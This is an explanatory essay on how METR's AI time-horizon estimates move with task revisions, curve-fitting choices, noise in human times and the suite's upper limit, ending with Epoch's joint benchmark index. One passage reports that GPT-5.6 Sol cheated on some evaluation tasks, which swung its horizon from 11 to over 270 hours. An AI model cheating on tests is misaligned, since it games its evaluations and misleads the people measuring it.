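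According to the contributor, easier tasks tend to have measured times and harder tasks estimated times. If the measured times are too short and the estimated times too long, short tasks will seem harder than their labeled times suggest, and long tasks will seem easier. The worked example has the same tilt, and the contributor concludes that it would make progress look artificially fast.

The contributor tested the idea on the 2025 data by dropping all the tasks whose lengths were estimated, and the trend hardly changed. METR may have corrected its estimates well. Or models may have failed almost all of these tasks, so that labeling a failed task as 10 hours or 18 made little difference. The contributor warned that label errors might matter more for later models. Newer models do pass some of the long tasks, and most of the long tasks in the revised suite have estimated lengths, so the 2025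 test is less reassuring about the 2026 trend.

Correcting a task's label changes its position on the time axis without any new runs. A longer label usually raises the horizon of a model whose horizon is near that length, whether the model passed or failed the task, because a pass then counts for more and a failure counts against the model less. If the maintainers in the worked example added no tasks but doubled every label near the newer model's horizon, that horizon would rise from 128 to 256 minutes. The models would then be five doublings apart, and the doubling time would fall from six months to 4.8.

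METR changed the human times for 26 tasks in TH1.1. Its announcement doesn't break these changes down by direction or task length, so the new times could have strengthened or weakened the effect of the added tasks.

### Can short tasks change a long horizon?

Tasks near a model's horizon affect the horizon estimate most, but much shorter or longer tasks can affect it too. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, the horizon and the slope, so an unexpected result at one end can change the curve's shape at the other.

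Suppose a suite has only 15-minute and four-hour tasks, and a model passes 95% of the former and 60% of the latter. The logistic curve through these two points falls to 50% at 6.2 hours, which is the model's horizon. If the model passes only 90% of the 15-minute tasks, the horizon rises to 7.5 hours. The model has done worse, but the curve now declines more gently between 15 minutes and four hours. Because it keeps this gentler slope beyond four hours, it takes longer to fall from 60% to 50%. The suite has no tasks longer than four hours to test whether this is right.

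METR found the same effect in real data. When it replaced every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Conversely, according to METR's note on limits, doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

In principle, adding a batch of short tasks could by itself lower older models' horizons and raise newer ones'. If GPT-4 fails most of the tasks, its horizon falls. If a frontier model occasionally fails them too, its curve becomes flatter and its horizon rises. But METR saw a substantial effect on the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, which is closest to the upper end of the suite, so this flattening probably doesn't explain much of GPT-5's 55% rise.

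### Does this explain METR's revision?

The best evidence comes from the three models that METR ran on both suites with its old software, because the software change can't affect this comparison. The new tasks lowered GPT-4o's horizon, left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged and raised o3's, so the ratio of o3's horizon to GPT-4o's rose from about 10 to about 19. The mechanism would produce this pattern if, compared with old tasks of the same length, the new tasks are harder at a few minutes, about as hard at one hour and easier at a couple of hours. However, the comparison covers only three models, and the estimates still include random variation between runs.

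The suite also grew mostly in the range where both GPT-4's and GPT-5's horizons lie. HCAST tasks start at about a minute, and tasks of less than eight hours account for 41 of the net gain of 58.

Differences in difficulty could produce both shifts without being extreme. GPT-4 0314's fall of 35% and GPT-5's rise of 55% are each about 0.63 doublings. Suppose half the tasks near each model's horizon were new or changed, roughly the proportion in the whole suite, and the success curves were symmetric. The new short tasks would then need to be as hard as old ones about 2.4 times as long, and the new long tasks as easy as old ones about 2.4 times shorter. Single tasks often differ by more than this, but a gap this size is more substantial when it is an average over many tasks.

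The claim that the added tasks differ in this way is an inference. METR suspects that their difficulty is distributed slightly differently, but its announcement gives no separate success rates for added and retained tasks. A direct test would compare success rates on the added and unchanged tasks at each length. If the explanation is right, GPT-4 should do worse on added tasks that take humans a few minutes than on unchanged tasks of the same length, and GPT-5 should do better on added tasks that take a few hours. If neither is true, the updated tasks, the new human times or chance must account for more of the change.

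The way METR chooses tasks could explain why short and long ones would differ. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within one or two years, and acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias. This rule would tend to keep short tasks that are unusually hard for models. It would have little effect on tasks that take many hours, since until recently models failed nearly all of them. Overestimating how long the longest tasks take would add to this difference.

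Claude Opus 4.5 fits this explanation less well. If tasks became steadily easier for their length as they got longer, its horizon should have risen by at least as much as GPT-5's, but it rose by only 11%. The new tasks of around five hours may be harder for their length than those of two or three hours. The old estimate of 289 minutes may also have been too high, since its confidence interval reached 21 hours.

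## How do estimates move when only the fitting method changes?

On 3 March 2026, METR lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% after finding a mistake in its fitting procedure. The tasks, the human completion times and the models' results did not change.

### A penalty on steep curves

METR's fit is supposed to choose the horizon h and slope β that make a model's results most likely. Until March, METR's code maximised something slightly different:

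C × log-likelihood − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the results. The second term is a penalty that grows with the slope, and C sets how much weight the results get relative to the penalty. Statisticians often add such a penalty, known as regularisation, to keep a fit from following noise too closely. This one pulled every slope towards zero, which made every curve too shallow. METR now considers that pull poorly motivated and has raised C from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty too weak to matter.

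A shallower slope also moves the horizon, and the direction depends on how strong the model is. Because the penalty applies only to the slope, the fitted curve still predicts the right total number of successes. For a model that passes most of the suite, a shallower curve predicts fewer successes on short tasks and makes up the total with more on long tasks, so the point where it crosses 50% moves to longer tasks. For a model that fails most of the suite, the crossing point moves to shorter tasks.

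For example, a suite might have tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 17 hours, with a midpoint of 32 minutes. Two models have the usual slope of 0.6 per doubling and horizons of 4 and 256 minutes. The table shows what happens if a penalty flattens both slopes to 0.48 while each model's total number of successes stays the same.

| Model | Horizon, slope 0.6 | Horizon, slope 0.48 | 80% horizon, slope 0.6 | 80% horizon, slope 0.48 |
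|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 4 min | 3.3 min | 48 sec | 26 sec |
| Stronger | 256 min | 315 min | 52 min | 43 min |

The two horizons were six doublings apart and are now 6.6 apart, so the doubling time comes out 9% too short. METR found the same pattern in its own estimates. The penalty had lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, with less effect on those in between. The January revision also lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, but the penalty's effect came from a line of code.

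The penalty was part of METR's method before and after the January revision, so it probably explains little of the difference between the two suites, but it made growth look somewhat too fast on both. If Claude Opus 4.5 had lost the full 20% and GPT-4 0314 had stayed at 3.5 minutes, the doubling time between them would have risen from 151 days to 159. The January revision had a much larger effect, shortening the doubling time between GPT-4 0314 and GPT-5 by 40 days.

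The 80% horizon behaves differently because it depends directly on the slope:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, β is about 0.87 and the 80% horizon is a fifth of h. With a slope of 0.48, it is less than a seventh. In the example, the stronger model's h rises by 23%, but this fraction falls by a third, so its 80% horizon drops. For the weaker model, both h and the fraction fall, so its 80% horizon drops too. The penalty also lowered the 80% horizons of all models in METR's data, with a larger effect on earlier models.

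### Failures on very easy tasks

Even without the penalty, the curves are less steep than they could be. As the previous section described, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9 if METR counts every task under 15 minutes as solved. This happens because a likelihood fit gives heavy weight to unexpected failures. When the curve predicts success with probability p and the model fails, the failure adds −ln(1 − p) to the loss that the fit minimizes. That is 0.69 at a predicted 50% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so one failure on a task with near-certain predicted success adds as much loss as ten failures on tasks with even odds.

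AI models do occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fit avoids most of the cost by making the whole curve shallower.

METR tried several ways around the problem:

- It gave all models one shared slope, so that a few odd failures could not flatten a single model's curve.
- It capped predicted success at 99.5%, partly because people also fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts.
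- It replaced the logistic curve with other shapes, including a Weibull curve from survival analysis, which treats failing a task like a death.
- It minimised squared errors instead of maximising likelihood, which limits the cost of any one surprise.
- It dropped the formula altogether and used rolling averages and other flexible fits that follow the observed success rates.

For Opus 4.6, reasonable fitting methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about two. Estimates for other models generally moved less. Across recent models, the alternative methods lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

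To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to a model's remaining results, and predicted how the model would do on the missing family. The shared slope gave the best predictions on both of METR's measures of error. A separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. But several other methods, including METR's standard logistic fit and the Weibull curve, predicted almost as well, so this test doesn't show which curve is correct.

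The choice of slope matters a lot for the newest step in the trend. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is just over eight hours instead of twelve. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as METR researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Going from five hours to twelve in that time implies a doubling every two months, while going from five to eight implies one nearly every four months. A shared slope might also lower Opus 4.5's horizon, which would shorten the second doubling time somewhat.

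METR notes that reasonable fitting choices generally keep the estimates inside the confidence intervals. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to contain very different estimates. Staying inside the intervals is also weak evidence that the trend is unchanged, because redrawing the tasks tends to move the estimates for neighbouring models in the same direction, whereas changing the fitted curve mainly moves the estimate for the model at the top of the suite.

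In its January note on the limits of the metric, METR had already said that a spline, a more flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, would estimate the 80% horizon better than a two-parameter logistic. It had kept the logistic partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand, and partly because the 80% horizon had started out as little more than a robustness check.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs, using a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the AI models in nearly the same order, but their time horizons agreed only to within about an order of magnitude. That agreement is too loose to establish how many doublings separate two releases.

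### Noise in the human times

METR's fit treats every human time as exact. When METR compared repeated successful attempts at the same tasks, it found that about 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging several attempts reduces this error, but most of the longest tasks have only an estimated time, and estimates are even noisier.

In any noisy set of measurements, the largest values are more likely to be too high than too low. Some tasks labeled as 20 hours probably take people much less, and a model that passes them gets too much credit. Noise also flattens the fitted curve, because it scatters easy tasks among the long ones and hard tasks among the short ones. For the strongest models, both effects lengthen the 50% horizon.

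METR first tested this by capping every label at eight hours. The horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, and those of older models changed less. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that gross overestimates of the lengths of the longest tasks aren't responsible for the high figures. That is reasonable, but when no label exceeds eight hours, a horizon above eight hours is an extrapolation that depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

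The second test, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds noise to the labels on purpose. METR made 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the curves, and measured how the horizon changed as the noise increased. It then extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise at all:

horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(kλ)

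λ = 1 means adding as much noise as the labels already contain, and λ = −1 means removing the existing noise. If adding that much noise multiplies the horizon by 1.5 on average, removing it should divide the horizon by 1.5.

The table shows METR's noise-adjusted horizons for Opus 4.6, with the change from each method's unadjusted estimate.

| Method | 50% horizon | Change | 80% horizon | Change |
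|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic with 99.5% cap | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

Before the adjustment, the 50% horizons from these four methods ranged from just over eight hours to twelve. Afterwards, they were all within about an hour of one another. The shared slope barely changes, probably because noise can't flatten the curve of one model alone. The corrections also overlap, so someone who takes a third off for the choice of curve and another third for noise would count much of the same error twice.

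The adjustment is very uncertain because it extends a trend into a region with no data. In METR's simulations for Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the labels already contain increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR thinks label noise may inflate frontier models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by around 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

According to METR's analysis, noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. Correcting for it would therefore flatten the trend by lowering the newest estimates. Opus 4.6 came out about 1,060 days after GPT-4 0314. If its horizon is 12 hours and GPT-4's is 3.5 minutes, the doubling time between them is about 138 days. With Opus 4.6's noise-adjusted horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, it is about 151 days.

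METR also found that removing the family weights, or leaving out the very short SWAA tasks, changed horizons by less than 10%. It still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The logistic curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption with the results of 26 AI models on the revised suite's 228 tasks. They started from the shared-slope logistic, since it had predicted held-out results best, and replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

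ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

α is an AI model's ability, and f(log₂ t) is the average difficulty of tasks that take people time t. The function f can only rise as t increases, and it is the same for every AI model. METR had also tried flexible curves, but they did no better than the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably because METR fitted a separate curve to each model.

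They also fitted a fuller item response model, in which each task has its own difficulty and tasks in the same family tend to be similarly difficult. This version accounts for repeated runs on a task usually ending the same way. AI models either passed every run or failed every run on a task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Running a model eight times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

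The fitted difficulty is almost flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, 20-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 3-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

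Nguyen and Fithian tested their two fits on task families left out of the fitting, using four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both did better than the shared-slope logistic in all twelve combinations. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the improvement was too uncertain to establish.

The horizons of six models in this range changed substantially, some enough to fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves are nearly identical to the old one. This change mostly moves the horizons of GPT-4-era models, where the trend since 2023 begins, while METR's alternative curves mostly move the horizons of the newest models.

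The paper's result suggests that horizons in the flat stretch could be unusually sensitive to revisions of the suite, though the paper doesn't study such revisions. If difficulty rises only a fifth as fast there as elsewhere, a change in difficulty that would normally move a horizon by a quarter of a doubling moves it by 1.25 doublings, enough to cut an eight-minute horizon to about three and a half minutes. Both versions of GPT-4 had horizons in this range before and after the January revision.

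METR's own estimates should be steadier than this, because its straight-line assumption lets results at every task length influence the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Their own horizons match METR's less closely. METR's chart may therefore track ability better than it tracks the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

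This supports the trend, since ability can grow steadily even where task length is a poor guide to difficulty, but it gives less support for taking "four minutes" literally. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the match depends on difficulty being close to a straight line over most of the range. They see no reason to assume this will continue for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

### How much of this affects the doubling time?

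Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's data, and other reanalyses also find that the doubling time is more stable than the horizons. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* refitted 18 frontier models, assuming only that success doesn't rise with task length, and still found a doubling time of roughly four months. This source is a personal web page, which is weaker evidence than a reviewed paper. Agreement about past growth doesn't show how growth will continue, since *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four different trend shapes fit the same data about equally well.

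In the reanalysis that ErnestScribbler posted on 29 November 2026, the doubling time always moved by less than 10%, but the horizons were much less stable. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. A two-hour horizon could then be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours.

Accounting for the failed human attempts that METR leaves out raised time horizon estimates by 28–47%. But even if the oldest model's estimate had risen by 28% and the newest's by 47%, the gap between them would have grown by only 0.2 doublings. GPT-2 and o3 are nearly twelve doublings apart, so the long-run doubling time would change by less than 2%.

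ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could matter more. If the people who attempted the long tasks worked twice as fast as those who attempted the short ones, the long tasks' human times would be half as long as they should be. Correcting them would roughly double the newest models' horizons and leave GPT-4's almost unchanged. The doubling time between GPT-4 0314 and Opus 4.5 would then fall from 151 days to about 131.

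This correction would make the trend steeper, whereas METR's corrections for noise would make it flatter. Both could apply at once, because using stronger people affects only the times that METR measured, and most of the longest tasks have estimated times. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test how it assigned people to tasks.

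## What happens when the newest models outgrow the suite?

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model passes and some that it fails. By early 2026, the newest models were passing many of the longest tasks in TH1.1, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. As Lee explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), this makes it hard to put an upper bound on what the models can do. The estimate depends increasingly on the shape of the fitted curve and on a few of the longest tasks.

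### Too few failures above the horizon

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so the slope of its success curve is about 0.41 per doubling of task length, shallower than the 0.6 in the earlier examples. On this curve, the model still has a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, and its chance falls to 10% only at about 480 hours, or nearly three months of full-time work. TH1.1 has no tasks close to that length, so it can't be used to test whether the model's success rate falls that slowly.

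A very different horizon would fit the available tasks almost as well. The table compares the 12-hour curve with a 24-hour curve that has the same 80% horizon.

| Task length | Success rate, 12-hour horizon | Success rate, 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 69% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 55% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 47% |
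| 240 hours | 14% | 26% |

The success curves for a 12-hour horizon and a 24-hour horizon differ by at most two percentage points on tasks of an hour or less, and by about nine points on tasks of 8 to 30 hours. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, so a model with the longer horizon would succeed on about three more of them.

METR ran into this limit when it fitted Opus 4.6's results with local regression, a flexible method that follows the data without assuming a formula. When METR added noise to the human times, the predicted success rate in some of these fits never fell to 50% within the suite's range of task lengths, so those fits gave no 50% horizon. A logistic curve always crosses 50% somewhere, so it gives a horizon even if no task is that long.

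The table gives a simplified calculation of how quickly the uncertainty grows as the suite's longest tasks get shorter. It assumes that task lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, that the slope is 0.6, and that the fit has to estimate both the horizon and the slope. If the suite includes tasks far longer than the horizon, the confidence interval runs from half the estimated horizon to twice it.

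| Longest task in the suite | Interval in each direction |
|---|---|
| Far above the horizon | factor of 2 |
| Four times the horizon | factor of 2.4 |
| Twice the horizon | factor of 3 |
| Equal to the horizon | factor of 4.6 |
| Half the horizon | factor of 9.5 |
| A quarter of the horizon | factor of 32 |

Real intervals are lopsided, with more room above the estimate than below it, because the missing tasks are all at the top.

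### What did the added long tasks buy?

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports its clearest gain in precision for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR had already called the old limit of more than 20 hours likely noise from limited data.

Opus 4.5's whole interval became 40% narrower on a logarithmic scale. If precision depended only on the total number of tasks, the increase from 170 to 228 would have narrowed it by 14%. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which would narrow the interval around an average over those tasks by about a third. Most of the narrowing therefore probably came from the added long tasks, although METR also ran the model again, and some of it could be due to chance.

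The improvement didn't last long. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, three weeks after releasing TH1.1. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, a larger ratio than Opus 4.5 had on the old suite.

An interval that wide makes forecasts hard to check. In January, Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6's interval contains that entire range. Cotra decided that her forecasts had been much too conservative, but she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying of the estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The data are compatible with her median forecast coming true ten months early, and also with Opus 4.6 being barely ahead of Opus 4.5.

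### How much can a handful of tasks matter?

The best illustration is METR's test without the 34 public tasks, which include all five RE-Bench problems. Excluding them cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The table shows the public tasks on which Opus 4.5 had room to improve.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: NanoGPT chat RL | 0% | 100% |
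| RE-Bench: Rust code contests | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: fix embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: "which does worse" | 0% | 0% |

The four RE-Bench gains add up to less than three tasks' worth of extra successes out of 228 tasks, about the number that separated the 12-hour and 24-hour curves above.

Removing the public tasks also slows the apparent pace of progress. With a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours, Opus 4.6's improvement over Opus 4.5 implies a doubling time of nearly five months instead of two. If the removal also changed Opus 4.5's horizon by up to 10% in either direction, the five-month estimate could be anywhere from about four to six and a half months.

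There is no strong reason to prefer the lower estimate. Anthropic denies training on the public tasks, which is the usual concern for leaving such tasks out, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. If the scores are legitimate, dropping them discards some of the best evidence about long tasks. But a suite that happened to have two RE-Bench problems instead of five could have given a noticeably different estimate, even if nobody had made a mistake.

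When METR both included the private tasks and corrected for noise in the human times, four fitting methods gave Opus 4.6 horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. With the headline estimate, the same set of runs therefore gives a range of about 5 to 12 hours. METR warns against taking the adjusted figures too seriously. It would also be wrong to infer from Opus 4.5's unadjusted five hours that there had been no progress, because only the Opus 4.6 figures have been corrected.

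### The 16-hour limit

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The suite's longest tasks are less than twice that length. Measurements below 16 hours can also be imprecise. Opus 4.6, for example, is below the limit and already has a very wide interval.

A point above the limit is still evidence that a model is strong, but it is much weaker evidence of how far the model is ahead of the last one, and a doubling time depends on that gap. METR's coverage was also becoming less complete. In August 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. METR says it has limited capacity and that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models.

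Scoring decisions also matter more for models near the top of the suite's range. METR's horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Counting a cheating run as a success rather than a failure raises the estimated horizon. A model in the middle of the range would also fail many longer tasks without cheating, which would limit the effect. A model near the top has few such failures, so reclassifying some runs can remove most of the failures that keep its estimate down.

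Only the lowest of the three figures is below METR's 16-hour limit, but it isn't necessarily the right one. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, in which case scoring the attempt as a failure understates the model's ability.

METR could instead emphasise the 80% horizon, which is about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, so the suite has plenty of shorter and longer tasks. Local regression could still estimate it from the noisier data, even where it couldn't find a 50% horizon. But the 80% horizon depends more on the choice of curve, and removing the public tasks generally changed it more than it changed the 50% horizon. The two horizons can also differ on whether a new model improves on older ones. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had recorded, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

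Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the 50% and 80% trends, since those two are similar to each other.

### Why not simply add longer tasks?

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to make. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

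Timing people on such tasks takes many hours of skilled work. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task in the current suite. For a 60-hour task, four complete attempts would take 240 hours and produce a single label. Twenty such tasks would need 4,800 hours, or well over two years of full-time work. This workload is a strong incentive to estimate the times instead, which brings back the label noise discussed earlier.

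Nguyen and Fithian warn that even if the timings were perfect, difficulty might not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If it were nearly flat from there to 120 hours, a small improvement could move a model from 30 hours to 120, which METR's chart would show as two doublings. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes humans, because checks that assume a straight line would miss a change in the rate.

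They also want to know whether human time predicts difficulty at all on a new set of tasks. It does on METR's software suite as a whole. It was a much weaker predictor when METR tried video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The question is especially important if the added tasks are more open-ended than the old ones.

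### The November 2026 update

METR published its second large revision on 20 November 2026. In the post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added new tasks, TH2, including more open-ended ones and some estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

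In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article contrasts this kind of work with coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can use that check in training.

The trend depends on whether METR fits these judgment tasks together with the coding tasks or reports them separately. A combined fit would lower the horizons of models whose horizons are near the length of the judgment tasks, because those tasks would be hard for their length. If METR reports them separately, the horizon can stay comparable with the old one, but it will describe only the kind of work that models are best at. Newsroom America doesn't say which METR did.

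The coverage also leaves out most of what one would need to compare the two suites, including the number of TH2 tasks, the source of their human times, which models METR ran on them, and how METR combined the new results with those from TH1.1. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and appendices on estimating difficulty, time-horizon diagnostics and a modelling method called MCI. The coverage reports none of those results and doesn't explain MCI.

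The update reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The 2025 paper's doubling time was about seven months, but Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months. That is closer to the later TH1.1 figure for models since 2023, and it makes the change look like a small acceleration.

Whether the trend looks faster or slower than before depends on which TH1.1 figure is the baseline. The new figure is shorter than the 131 days for models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. Even if the start dates matched, the comparison would mix the effect of the new tasks with the results of models released after January.

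### Did the longer tasks change earlier estimates?

The press coverage doesn't give both the old and new horizons for any one model, so this question remains open. However, METR's usual method limits the effect that longer tasks alone could have.

Suppose METR added 20 tasks of 60 hours each, kept everything else the same, and fitted each model separately. The table shows a rough calculation for three models. The calculation assumes about 14 existing tasks per doubling of length, up to 30 hours, and uses a slope of 0.41 for Opus 4.6 and 0.6 for the other two.

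| Model | Predicted successes out of 20 | Actual successes | Old horizon | New horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 0.05 | 0 | 3.5 min | 3.5 min |
| GPT-5 | 1.6 | 0 | 214 min | about 190 min |
| Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 2 | 12 h | about 8.5 h |
| Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 9 | 12 h | about 18 h |

Only Opus 4.6's horizon could change much, in either direction, and the trend would change with it. The implied doubling time from GPT-4 0314 to Opus 4.6 is 138 days with the old horizon, about 147 days if Opus 4.6 passes only two of the new tasks, and about 128 days if it passes nine.

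The two earlier findings about Opus 4.6 suggest a fall. Noise in the human times and occasional failures on very easy tasks both tend to make its curve too shallow, which leads it to predict too many successes on very long tasks. But overestimated lengths for the new tasks would have the opposite effect, because a model would get credit for 60 hours of work on a task that takes 20. The reanalysis that ErnestScribbler posted nine days after the update can't resolve this, because it varied the human times rather than the set of tasks.

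GPT-4 would be a useful control. If its time horizon has changed, the longer tasks alone don't explain it, and METR must also have changed the short tasks, human times, runs or fitting method. For example, METR might have started estimating task difficulty from all the models' results together, in which case a new model's successes could change the scores of models released years earlier.

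## What happens when one index re-estimates every model at once?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. METR fits each model separately, but Epoch estimates all models and benchmarks together, so every new score can change every number on the scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method because most benchmarks saturate within months or years, and two models have often never taken the same ones. They model each score as:

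score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the same logistic curve METR uses, except that the difficulty comes from the models' results instead of from how long the tasks take humans. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope by comparing WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well only when their ECI is near 145.

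### Most of the scores are missing

Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which makes 6,802 possible scores. They had 1,324 of them, or about 19%.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the original fit minimised the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. It used only the scores that exist, rather than counting missing ones as zeros or filling them in with averages. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

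Estimating every model at once lets Epoch compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them through shared benchmarks. But a model's position then depends on those other models' results.

### How can a new model move an old one?

Suppose model A scored 50% on benchmark X and 20% on benchmark Y, while model B was tested only on Y and scored 50%. We set A's index score to 100 and choose the unit so that 20 more points would raise a score on X from 50% to 80%.

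Only A has scores on both benchmarks, and one shared model isn't enough to estimate how steep Y is. If we assume that Y is as steep as X, Y's difficulty is 120. B scores 50% on Y, so B's capability is also 120.

Now a new model, C, scores 80% on both. Its result on X puts it at 120, 20 points above A. Over those 20 points, scores on Y rise from 20% to 80%, twice as far on the logistic scale as the rise from 50% to 80% on X. Y must therefore be twice as steep as we assumed, with a difficulty of 110, halfway between A and C.

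| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Ability before C | Ability after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| B | not taken | 50% | 120 | 110 |
| C | 80% | 80% | – | 120 |

B's lead over A has halved, although nobody re-tested B. If the three models came out a year apart, the new estimates show steady growth of 10 points a year. If we had kept B's old estimate, the chart would show a jump of 20 points followed by a year without progress. In this case the refit is an improvement, because the old value for B depended on a guess about Y.

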